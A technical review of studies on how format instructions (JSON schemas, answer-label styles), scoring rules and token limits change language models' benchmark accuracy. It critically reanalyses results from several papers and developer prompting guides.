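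The answer key may also be wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports five errors in a 150-question key for the last-letter task. In all five, the key has four letters but the correct answer has five, because one of the names has two parts, such as "Juan Pablo". Kurt's software permitted only four-letter answers. If Kurt used the same key, the software blocked the correct answers to these questions and may have pushed the model towards the answers in the key. That could account for up to five of the six extra answers.

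The rerun also doesn't show how much the format lowers scores, because Kurt never tried the improved prompt without the JSON request. JSON's seven-point lead over plain text could come from the better explanation of the task. Kurt did test the effect of enforcing a format that the prompt already requests, and found little harm. This fits the later result of Lee and colleagues, who traced most of the loss to the request.

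### Matching the prompts

Yuan and colleagues at American Express tried to make the prompts comparable by asking GPT-4o for its reasoning and then its answer in every condition. The conditions differed only in whether these went into ordinary text or into two fields in JSON, XML or YAML. The eight tasks included GSM8K, the last-letter and object-swap tasks, judgments about loan applicants, and questions about whether a program would compile.

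Their method treats the format and the rest of the instruction as two possible causes of a change in accuracy. To vary the instruction, they gave the model different roles. For word problems it was a mathematics teacher, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. The analysis of each task and format then went as follows:

1. Within each role, compare free-form and formatted answers to the same questions with McNemar's test. Combine the p-values from all the roles into one, allowing for the fact that the roles share the same questions.
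2. Hold the format fixed and test whether changing the role changes accuracy.
3. If both the format and the role have an effect, test whether the two are associated once the correctness of the answer is taken into account.

The results determine which of five causal diagrams fits each case. In one diagram, neither the format nor the instruction affects the answer. In two others, only the format or only the instruction does. In the last two, both do, and these diagrams differ only in whether they include the association tested in step 3.

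Yuan and colleagues report that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual threshold of 0.05, format had an effect in 2 of the 24 combinations, and chance alone would produce about one. At 0.1, it had an effect in 3, and chance alone would produce about two. The two effects at the 0.05 threshold were a loss of 2.7 points on object swaps in JSON and a gain of 3.7 points on the last-letter task in YAML.

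This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not have the large losses that Tam and colleagues found in earlier models. It is weaker evidence that the format had no effect at all, because some of the tests were small and others were easy. The set on computer networks has only 40 questions, and a rise in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON was counted as no effect. On GSM8K and the object swaps, GPT-4o scored over 95% in free form, so there were few hard questions on which a format could lower its accuracy.

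The two sets of loan judgments are much larger, with 1,782 items each, and no format changed accuracy on either by more than two points. If JSON had a sizeable effect on such judgments, it would have appeared here. But the model only had to decide whether a statement about an applicant was sound, which takes less working out than the competition mathematics where Lee and colleagues found their most consistent losses.

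Other models in the same study did lose accuracy. GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the object swaps when the prompt asked for JSON, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. So matched prompts do not remove the loss for every model, even on a task the model does almost perfectly in free form. OpenAI's o3, which has hidden thinking, lost nothing on the three tasks Yuan and colleagues tested it on.

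### Replacing the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, kept the prompts varied and changed the scoring. They asked whether prompt sensitivity is a weakness of the models or a product of how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option-label style and how they requested the answer.

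They first scored the answers by traditional methods. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, and extracted an answer by fixed rules on the open-ended ones. They then had the models write out their answers and gave each one to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the question and the correct answer, to decide whether it matched the correct answer in meaning.

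The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the traditional method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with the model judge.

Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings. An average of 1 means every template puts the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

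| Benchmark | Models compared | Traditional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH. The traditional scorer for that benchmark already simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones, so it missed few correct answers. This suggests that a carefully written scoring program can be as good as a model judge.

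The ranking on GPQA remained unstable even with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that the order still changed quite often between templates. When Hua and colleagues included their three closed models, the average rose to 0.90. However, adding models that are clearly better than the rest makes a ranking look steadier, because a change of template is unlikely to move them out of the top places.

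A model judge can make mistakes, so Hua and colleagues compared it with human raters. The raters graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, which made 600 answers per benchmark. They seldom disagreed with one another, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost the same scores.

Human raters gave all 12 answers the same verdict on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. The share with a changed verdict was 14% on ARC-Challenge, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA. No scoring program was involved, so the wording changed the answers themselves. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

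Two features of the design limit what it can show about how much format instructions lower scores. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed how the models answered as well as how the answers were marked, since the traditional method never let the model write anything. Some of the new stability may therefore come from letting the models answer in their own way, with or without an explanation. They also measured sensitivity by how far scores varied between templates, so it would have been zero if all 12 had lowered accuracy by the same amount compared with free-form answers.

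### What a 34-point gap between labels can show

Lim and Lim found that the MMLU score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 47% to 81% when numbers replaced letters as labels. Their exact-match rule makes it hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong form, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that wording affects what a model can do.

They published compliance rates for the harder MMLU-Pro, where the same model showed a similar gap, scoring 25% with letters and 53% with numbers. Every reply was one of the permitted labels when the model used numbers, but only 32% were when it used letters. The other 68% scored zero regardless of the answer they contained, so the model's true accuracy with letters could be anywhere from 25%, if all of those replies contained the wrong answer, to 93%, if all contained the right one. The score with numbers falls well inside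 that range, so the results are compatible with letters making the model worse, better or no different at answering the questions.

Many of the rejected replies, across all the models, were numerals. When Lim and Lim counted these as acceptable, the number of models that gave an acceptable reply more than 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13 out of 20. A model that replies "2" instead of "B" has not followed the instruction, but it may well have chosen the correct option.

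In another experiment, they deleted the text of the MMLU options and left only the labels, so a model could do no better than guess. Valid guesses should be right 25% of the time. Averaged over 17 models, the score was 23% when the labels were numbers but only 14% when they were letters. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain a score below chance, so the shortfall must come mainly from replies in the wrong form. Some of these may have been sensible, such as a remark that the options were missing.

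Worked examples also closed most of the gap for the large Llama. With three examples in the prompt, its MMLU-Pro accuracy rose to 41% with letters and fell to 48% with numbers. The spread across letters, numbers and Roman numerals shrank from 45 points to 6.5. Three examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about the subjects, but they showed it what a reply should look like. Averaged over all 20 models, however, the examples made no significant difference with any style of label.

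The strict rule makes sense for Lim and Lim's purpose, which was to find out whether models can carry out a very simple instruction. A program that accepts only a bare letter would fail on two-thirds of this model's replies. But it would be a mistake to read 47% as a measure of what the model knows.

### Does the gap grow with scale?

Lim and Lim write that making models larger does not remove their sensitivity to labels and "may even exacerbate it". They point to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, whose scores spread more widely across label styles than those of smaller Qwen models. Their own results for the Qwen family do not match this description. Spread is the gap between a model's best and worst MMLU scores across the three label styles, and the last column is the share of valid replies on MMLU-Pro.

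| Model | Spread across labels (points) | Valid replies with letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 37.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 55.9 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 49.6 | 7 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 85 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.8 | 97 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.2 | 95 |
| Qwen 72B | 7.8 | 85 |
| Llama 1B | 5.2 | 89 |
| Llama 3B | 4.0 | 90 |
| Llama 8B | 62.5 | 15 |
| Llama 70B | 72.2 | 32 |

The largest Qwen has a wider spread than the 7B and 32B models, but the three smallest have spreads five to seven times as wide. The claim holds only if the comparison starts at 7 billion parameters. Even then, it rests on differences of a few points, and the 72B model was tested on only about 700 questions.

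Llama shows the opposite pattern, with small spreads in its two smallest models and very large ones at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Across these families, then, the spread does not consistently rise or fall with size. Compliance predicts it much better. Of the 20 models, the eight that gave a valid letter more than 80% of the time had spreads of at most 8 points, while the other twelve had spreads of 13 to 72 points. This is what one would expect if most of the sensitivity came from replies that the scorer rejected.

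### Scoring accuracy separately from compliance

A single score under a strict rule mixes two things, whether the model was right and whether it followed the format. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, proposed a way to separate them without paying people to read every answer. They start from two quantities that a program can count, the compliance rate and a "systematic" score:

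systematic score = answers that are correct and follow the format / all answers

The quantity of interest is the true accuracy, which a perfect reader would find by giving credit to every correct answer, whatever its form. Do and colleagues estimate it by dividing one count by the other:

estimated true accuracy = systematic score / compliance rate

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, of which 120 follow the format and 72 of those are correct. The systematic score is 36% and the compliance rate is 60%. Dividing the score by the compliance rate gives an estimated true accuracy of 60%, which is the accuracy among the compliant answers. The formula assumes that the other 80 answers, which the program couldn't read, were correct at the same rate.

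Lim and Lim's large Llama shows how badly that assumption can fail. Its systematic score on MMLU-Pro with letters was 25% and its compliance rate was 32%, which gives an estimated true accuracy of 79%. With numbers, the estimate is 53%, the same as the raw score. The correction therefore turns a 28-point deficit for letters into a 26-point lead. Letters are unlikely to make the model that much better. It probably tended to reply with a bare letter on questions it found easy, so the readable answers were an unusually good sample.

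Do and colleagues warn that their estimate is reliable only when compliance is high enough for the number of questions, and 78% of their estimates passed this check. But the check concerns random error in a small sample, so it can't detect a sample that consists mostly of easy questions.

Do and colleagues applied the method to four models, eight tasks and 15 formats, and large differences remained after the correction. Mistral 7B had an estimated accuracy of 59% when it had to give the letter of an option and 4% when it had to give the text. These were multiple-choice questions with no more than four options, so a model that knew none of the answers would have scored at least 25% by guessing. The 4% is therefore a sign that the correction failed. The formula cannot correct the score of a model that never follows the format instruction, and in that case they set the estimate to zero. Gemma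 7B almost never put its answer in triple quotation marks as instructed, so its estimated accuracy in that format was close to zero.

Do and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence that compliance matters. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU with seven ways of marking off the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets, and its estimated accuracy had a standard deviation of about 15 points across them. After they trained the model on 6,500 examples in these formats, its average compliance rate rose from 73% to 99.6%, and the standard deviation fell to less than one point. The training may also have made the model better at answering in unfamiliar formats, so the result does not prove that the earlier differences were all scoring errors.

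### Losses that better scoring does not remove

These findings explain much of the prompt sensitivity on multiple-choice tests, but not all the losses that other researchers report for reasoning tasks. Lee and colleagues still found losses with a corrected scorer and with their fullest prompts, and Fan found large losses in weaker models even though every response parsed.

Yuan and colleagues' tests of small models show both real losses and scoring losses. They gave the models GSM8K problems and analysed the results twice. The first analysis kept only questions for which a model produced valid output in every role, and the second kept all questions and counted malformed output as wrong.

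| Model | Questions included | Free-form accuracy (%) | JSON accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Valid output only | 91.9 | 88.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | All | 87.9 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Valid output only | 84.1 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 83.6 | 58.6 |

The size of Phi's loss depends on how malformed answers are scored. The loss is 17 points if they count as wrong, but only 3 points, and not significant, if they are left out. An evaluator who counted them as wrong would conclude that JSON harms the model's reasoning, when most of the loss came from syntax errors in brackets and quotation marks.

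The rule hardly matters for Llama, which lost about 24 points even on questions where all its output was valid. The scorer required an exact match, so it could still have rejected a correct number with a unit attached. But such an error would probably have affected XML too, and Llama's valid XML answers were 88.2% correct, compared with 87.5% for its free-form answers to the same questions.

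## The view that only models near their limits lose accuracy

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, answering in JSON lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on word problems by about 24 points but barely lowered GPT-4o's scores on most tasks. One explanation for such differences is that formatting the answer uses the same capacity as solving the problem, so a model makes more mistakes only when the problem already takes most of that capacity.

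Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. To write valid JSON, a model must track open brackets, field order, value types and quotation marks token by token while it works through the problem. Fan calls the resulting conflict "capacity competition".

### A prose prompt with the same content

Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-Hard (hard competition problems), two kinds of logic puzzle, and MMLU-Pro questions on law, physics and philosophy. The MATH-Hard results below are averages of three runs, but most of the others come from single runs.

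The free-form prompt was a one-line instruction to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt had seven main fields with 24 subfields, and the model had to repeat many of these for every known value and every step.

Fan's prose prompt asks for the same content under labelled headings, so it shows how much of a drop comes from the extra content and how much from JSON. These are the MATH-Hard scores in %:

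| Model | Free-form | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | about 89 | 88.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.6 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36 points, 8 with the extra content and another 28 when JSON was added. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 and 19 points at the same two steps. GPT-4o lost 11 points, falling from 53% to 42%. Sonnet scored about the same with every prompt.

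Models lost little accuracy on questions they usually answered correctly. Fan's rule of thumb is that requiring a format is safe on benchmarks where the model's free-form accuracy is above 90%, and that the largest losses occur below about 70%. GPT-4o-mini lost between 8 and 26 points on the harder benchmarks, but Sonnet lost nothing on any of the five.

### Haiku's unfinished answers

Haiku's 36-point loss is the largest in the main experiment, but most of it came from unfinished answers. Fan's software stopped answers at 2,048 tokens. With the JSON prompt, Haiku reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems, and those accounted for 45 of its roughly 47 wrong answers.

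Fan reports that the scoring program never failed to extract an answer, and concludes that all the losses reflect genuine reasoning errors. That cannot be right for Haiku, because the final answer was the last field in the schema, so a response that stopped early would usually not contain one. If the program still found a number, it was probably an intermediate result. Fan also classifies 20 of the 35 problems that Haiku solved only in free form as "reasoning omissions", but most of those omissions were presumably steps that Haiku had no tokens left to write.

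Fan then raised the limit:

| Token limit | Haiku's accuracy in JSON (%) | Answers that reached the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 52.5 | 49 |
| 4,096 | 81.7 | 9 |
| 8,192 | 84.0 | 2 |

The highest limit removed 87% of the loss. The remaining gap of 4.7 points is about five problems in a hundred. In a single run, that gap would not be significant under an exact McNemar's test, even if all the changes went in the same direction (p = 0.06).

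Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, which was also slightly better than its score with the prose prompt in the main experiment. So Haiku's 28-point drop from prose to JSON came mostly from the extra tokens that brackets and repeated field names use up. The drop matters to anyone who keeps the limit at 2,048, but it does not show that JSON made Haiku reason worse.

Token limits can lower accuracy even when no format is required. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, 59% of answers reached a 256-token limit, and accuracy was 51.6%. With a 512-token limit, 3% of answers reached the limit, and accuracy was 92.0%. Token limits can also lower the free-form baseline used to measure a format's effect on accuracy. In Verma's first attempt at that measurement, this model's free-form score was 27% because hidden thinking had been left on and used up the tokens before the answer.

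Giving every model the same token limit does not solve the problem, because some models write far more than others. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), 31% of answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an 8,000-token limit, compared with 2% from a version trained further.

GPT-4o-mini supports Fan's view much better. It never reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 moved its JSON score only from 34% to 36%, so the token limit doesn't explain its 28-point loss.

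### Two fields or twenty-four

Fan also varied the size of the JSON schema, again on MATH-Hard. The smallest had only an answer field. The next had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and a third asked for an approach and a list of steps. The last was the full schema from the main experiment. All scores are in %:

| Model | Free-form | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach and steps | Full schema |
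|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With the two-field schema, no model lost even one point, so JSON itself was harmless here, even for the two models that solved only a little over half the problems. Losses appeared when Fan asked for more fields. GPT-4o-mini's losses grew at each stage, as capacity competition predicts.

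With the answer-only schema, GPT-4o fell to 17%, as expected of a model that has to answer competition problems without any working. Haiku scored 89.7%, slightly more than in free form. It probably wrote out its reasoning even though the prompt specified "ONLY this JSON", because it is unlikely to do these problems equally well without working. Fan leaves this schema out of the argument because it removes the reasoning instead of competing with it.

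A larger schema has a longer prompt, more fields and deeper nesting, and Fan acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate their effects. Research on extracting data from documents offers a hint, as *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the total amount of output predicted failure better than the number of fields. Depth was a weak predictor, since the most deeply nested schema had the highest share of valid outputs. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images, depth mattered for small models. The validity of one 4-billion-parameter model's output dropped by around 40% on deeper schemas, while GPT-5 stayed above 95%. However, both results concern whether the output fits the schema, whereas GPT-4o-mini produced readable JSON with wrong answers.

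GPT-4o-mini may also have lost accuracy because Fan's full schema imposed a poor method, rather than because the model lacked capacity, and a stronger model may be better at working around that method. The schema seems designed for school word problems. Every step must result in a single number with a unit, and the model has to list the operations it will need before it starts. In a competition problem, a step often produces an expression or rules out a case, and a solver may not know the right operations until an attempt has failed. The prose prompt makes similar demands but allows the model to write other things as well.

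Haiku's results on MMLU-Pro fit this explanation quite well. JSON raised its accuracy on law by 15 points and lowered it on physics by 13. Fan notes that the schema made the model analyse each option in turn, which helps with legal questions, but physics questions need a continuous derivation. A model's spare capacity might differ between subjects, but a lack of capacity cannot explain the gain in law. These results come from single runs, and some of the physics answers may have been unfinished.

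### Why Haiku lost nothing in another study

Lee and colleagues tested the same Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics and found that asking for JSON slightly improved its score. At first sight this flatly contradicts Fan. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Fan | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 from MATH-Hard | 500 from MATH-500 |
| Required fields | 7, with 24 subfields | 2 (reasoning and answer) |
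| Token limit | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Free-form accuracy (%) | 88.7 | 91.8 |
| JSON accuracy (%) | 52.5 | 92.9 |

Problem difficulty is unlikely to matter much, because Haiku's free-form scores were only three points apart. Prompt length alone is not a good explanation either, because Lee and colleagues included schema descriptions and examples that made their prompts fairly long too.

Fan's own experiments show the effect of removing each of the other two differences. With the long schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%. With the two-field schema it was 90.3%, four points above free form in that batch. Either change removes most of the loss, and Lee and colleagues had both. Under similar conditions, then, both studies found that JSON did not lower Haiku's accuracy. Only Fan tested the long schema with plenty of tokens, and the gap of about five points in that condition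 remains unsettled.

This also limits how well either result describes Haiku in general. A developer can expect no loss on problems like these when asking it for a short JSON object, but may lose a third of the correct answers when asking for a long report with a low token limit.

### Formatting after the reasoning

Like Lee and colleagues, Fan tried separating reasoning from formatting. Fan asked each model to solve the problem in ordinary language first, then convert the solution to JSON within the same response. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, 5 points above its free-form result, although a difference of that size could easily be luck.

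But the two-phase prompt also used a smaller schema, with three main fields instead of seven, which may explain much of the recovery. Haiku and GPT-4o did at least as well with a two-field schema and no separate phase, and GPT-4o-mini reached 58.3% that way, about the same as with the two-phase prompt. The separate phase may still have helped GPT-4o-mini, since it scored only 47.1% when it filled in a schema of similar size directly.

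Fan then compared other ways of getting structured output. Several of these use function calling, a feature that lets a model pass its answer to a program as a set of named values. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MATH-Hard varied enormously:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Free-form | 60 |
| Solve first, then call the function in a second round | 59 |
| Two-phase prompt | 55 |
| JSON mode | 51 |
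| Full schema requested in the prompt | 34 |
| Forced function call | 10 |

The forced function call scored lowest because it left the model no place to reason before submitting its answer. This resembles GPT-4o's 17% score with the answer-only schema, and both results can be explained without a theory of competing demands. When GPT-4o could choose whether to call the function, it wrote text alongside the call in 70 of 100 responses and scored 57%, about the same as in free form. GPT-4o-mini wrote text alongside the call in only 8 of 100.

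Fan orders these methods by how much freedom they leave for reasoning, and the scores follow that order fairly closely. JSON mode and the instruction with the full schema both require JSON from the first character, yet GPT-4o-mini scored 17 points higher with JSON mode. The timing of the JSON cannot explain that difference, so what the model has to write must matter as well.

### Is there a measure of spare capacity?

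Fan's theory requires a way to identify which models are near their limits before seeing the loss. Accuracy on the same benchmark does not identify them. Haiku and Sonnet had almost identical free-form scores on MATH-Hard, but Haiku lost 36 points and Sonnet lost none. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o in free form but lost more than twice as much.

Fan concludes that Haiku and Sonnet differ in "surplus capacity". The theory would be circular if the only sign of surplus capacity were that a model kept its accuracy in JSON. There is also much less to explain once Haiku has enough tokens, because it then loses about 5 points, compared with 0.6 for Sonnet.

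To avoid circularity, Fan estimates a model's capacity on each benchmark from its free-form accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. Across 16 model-benchmark pairs, higher capacity was associated with smaller losses (correlation 0.50, p = 0.047). The correlation rose to 0.67 when Fan replaced Haiku's MATH-Hard result with the one from the higher token limit.

This capacity estimate is independent of the loss, but it measures general ability, and the 16 combinations come from only four models. Each model's estimate changes little between benchmarks because it averages mostly the same scores. The test is therefore closer to a comparison of four models than of 16 independent cases. On the hard mathematics, the two weaker models are both from OpenAI and date from 2024, while the two stronger ones are newer Anthropic models, so differences in training could produce the same correlation.

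Fan's other measure is the number of tokens a model needs. On the 77 MATH-Hard problems that both Claude models solved in free form, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Fan takes Sonnet's brevity as a sign of spare capacity. Brevity does affect whether an answer fits within 2,048 tokens, but the software sets that limit, not the model. Brevity is also a poor guide to ability across models. *StyleBench* (2025) found that smaller models did not consistently use more tokens than larger ones on AIME, an American mathematics competition, although they got far fewer problems right.

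Lee and colleagues tested ten models, which allows a broader check. The four with average free-form accuracy above 70% lost at most 0.9 points when asked to answer in a particular format, while the other six lost between 3.4 and 6.6. This supports Fan's view, at least as a rough rule for comparing models.

The same data do not fit the rule across tasks. The six open-weight models lost an average of 6.1 points on MATH-500, where their free-form accuracy averaged 82%. They lost just over 3 points on both ZebraLogic and GPQA, where their free-form accuracy averaged 59% and 44%, respectively. The comparison is not quite fair, because ZebraLogic and GPQA are multiple-choice tests and lucky guesses limit how far a score can fall. But both Olmo models scored above 90% on MATH-500 in free form, high enough for a format to be safe under Fan's rule. Each still lost more than 4 points with a two-field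 schema that did not lower GPT-4o-mini's score.

Among very small models, the loss in accuracy does not change steadily with size either. Ray also argues that models with up to 3 billion parameters have too little capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field, instead of just asking for JSON, lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. The smallest model may have lost less because it had fewer correct answers to begin with. A SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters became more accurate.

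An experiment on counting suggests a way to measure spare capacity directly. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026; a different Fan) first found the longest row of identical items that a model could count reliably. They then had the model count while doing a second task, such as applying a rule to a grid, with that task's difficulty set at 60% of the most the model could handle when doing it alone. They also used tasks of similar length that required almost no work, to measure the effect of the extra text by itself.

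Following a chain of pointers reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit to 67% of normal, while the easy tasks left it almost unchanged. The grid rule reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit to 81%, but an easy task of the same length also reduced it, to 91%. The other combinations had no clear effect. Dai and Fan conclude that they cannot tell from their results whether the two tasks share a resource or interfere in some other way.

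A similar test for formats would first measure how large a schema each model can fill in correctly when the problem is trivial. It would then combine schemas with problems of known difficulty, and the theory would have to predict in advance how much accuracy each model loses. Nobody has reported such a test, so "spare capacity" is for now a plausible name for whatever makes some models more robust than others.

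### The strongest models

The claim that strong models are unaffected rests mainly on Sonnet's results, and one of Fan's checks casts doubt on it. When Fan repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Its scores with free-form answers and smaller schemas did not change.

Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service and keeps the original figures. That is possible, since a change that affected only long answers would produce this pattern. But a strong model losing 30 points with a large schema also contradicts the theory. Without knowing the cause, one cannot discard the later runs, so Sonnet's immunity to large schemas is less certain than the main table suggests.

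Fan also looked for losses in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 AIME problems, it scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). On GPQA-Diamond it scored 4 points lower in JSON, which is also not significant.

Across the two tests combined, Opus got 27 questions right only in free form and 12 right only in JSON (p = 0.02). Fan describes this analysis as exploratory. It leaves out a third test of 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The split on that test was 41 to 40, and including it raises the p-value to 0.17. These results justify a larger experiment, but they do not establish that JSON makes Opus less accurate.

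Even if the AIME loss is real, it does not clearly support the theory. Opus had a free-form score of 96%, well inside the range where Fan expects little or no effect. It scored 29% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Fan explains the lack of a loss there by arguing that the problems were too far beyond the model for the format to matter. Yet Opus got 81 of them right in one format and wrong in the other. Many of those problems must have been close to the limit of what it could solve, and JSON helped almost exactly as often as it hurt.

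Turning on hidden thinking raised Opus's JSON score on AIME from 91.0% to 94.7%, a gain of five problems, which is again too few to show much. Fan suggests building a set of problems on which Opus gets 50–70% right, because the theory predicts its largest losses there. If a long schema did not lower Opus's score on such a set, even with enough tokens to finish every answer, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

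## The view that better instruction-following makes wording matter more

A model can lose points on a benchmark by following the prompt exactly. Suppose two models get the same question, with an instruction to answer with only a letter. One follows the instruction and so answers without visible reasoning. The other ignores it, works through the question and then gives its answer. If the question takes several steps, the second model is more likely to be right, and many scorers will accept its answer.

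If this is how format instructions lower scores, the effect is largest in the models that follow instructions best. Developers train each generation to follow instructions more closely, so the effect could grow as models improve. Fan's theory of spare capacity predicts the opposite.

### How following an instruction can lower a score

Let *c* be a model's compliance rate with the instruction, *d* its accuracy when it answers directly and *r* its accuracy when it reasons first. Its score, *S*, is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by how often it does each:

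S = c × d + (1 − c) × r

In free form the model always reasons, so it scores *r*. The format cost is therefore

r − S = c × (r − d)

In words, the cost is the share of answers without reasoning, multiplied by the accuracy that reasoning would have added. Here are two invented models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning, *r* (%) | 70 | 85 |
| Accuracy when answering directly, *d* (%) | 45 | 55 |
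| Compliance rate, *c* | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Score under the instruction, *S* (%) | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| Format cost (points) | 10.0 | 29.4 |

The weaker model's score is 0.40 × 45 + 0.60 × 70 = 60.0, and the stronger model's is 0.98 × 55 + 0.02 × 85 = 55.6. The stronger model does better both with and without reasoning, but its overall score is lower because nearly all its answers are direct, while most of the weaker model's answers come after reasoning.

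The order reverses only because the models comply at different rates. If both always complied, the stronger one would lead 55 to 45. If the weaker model complies 40% of the time, the stronger one falls behind once it complies more than 83% of the time.

The drop in score also depends on how much reasoning helps with the questions. In Kurtulush's tests, reasoning helped a great deal on GSM8K and very little on MMLU.

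### When the formula applies

The formula assumes a scorer that accepts answers in the wrong form. If the scorer accepts only a bare letter, every answer that breaks the instruction gets zero, and the score becomes *c* × *d*. The weaker model then scores 18% and the stronger one 54%. The stronger model's 4-point deficit becomes a 36-point lead, though neither model's answers have changed. Lim and Lim used a strict scorer of this kind, so the low scores they found can't show that obeying the instruction hurts performance.

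A model that breaks the instruction has not always reasoned. The models that gave Lim and Lim's scorer a numeral instead of a letter disobeyed without doing any working. Models can also comply in part, as Hakim's large models did when asked for the answer alone.

The formula also assumes that compliance is unrelated to difficulty. Strictly, the drop in score is *c* times the average benefit of reasoning on the questions where the model complied. A model that answers easy questions with a letter but works through the hard ones despite the instruction could comply most of the time and lose almost nothing. Finally, a model with hidden thinking can reason before it writes the letter, so *d* may be almost as high as *r*.

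Fan's experiments may contain a real example. With the answer-only schema, GPT-4o fell from 56% to 17% on competition problems, but GPT-4o-mini fell only from 59% to 54%. GPT-4o-mini probably still wrote out its working, since it scored 10% with a forced function call. If 10% is a fair estimate of its *d*, the formula gives a compliance rate of about 11%. The same *d* would give GPT-4o a compliance rate of 85%.

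On this reading, two models that were about equally accurate in free form ended up 37 points apart because one followed the prompt's instruction and the other, GPT-4o-mini, did not. This is only an inference from the scores. Reading the outputs would settle it, since any working shown in GPT-4o-mini's answers would mean it had ignored the instruction.

### What developers report

Developers report that newer models take prompts more literally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, the GPT-5 models follow instructions significantly better than earlier models, but as a side effect they can struggle with vague or conflicting ones. Benchmark prompts sometimes contain such conflicts. A prompt might include instructions both to reason step by step and to answer with only a letter, and a model that mostly ignores the second instruction avoids the problem.

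For a later model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works. Older prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed it. OpenAI warns that this detail can narrow GPT-5.5's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. This may be relevant to Fan's long schema, which prescribed a method as well as a format. OpenAI also advises developers to remove descriptions of the output structure from the prompt and use Structured Outputs, its feature for enforcing a schema. It says this increases accuracy, but gives no figures.

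Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives a more specific example of a score that falls because a model follows instructions more closely. Anthropic says the model reads prompts literally, especially at low settings of "effort", which controls how much work it puts into a task. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another unless the prompt says so. Anthropic warns that if a code-review prompt asks for only serious problems, Opus 4.8 may find more bugs than its predecessors but leave out the minor ones. Developers often measure recall, the share of real bugs that a model reports, and these omissions can lower it.

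Suppose a program has 20 bugs, 5 of them serious. An older model finds 10 and reports them all, despite the instruction, so its recall is 50%. A newer model finds 16, including the 5 serious ones, and reports only those 5. Its recall is 25%, although it found more bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* contains much the same warning. Both guides suggest asking for every bug and filtering the list afterwards.

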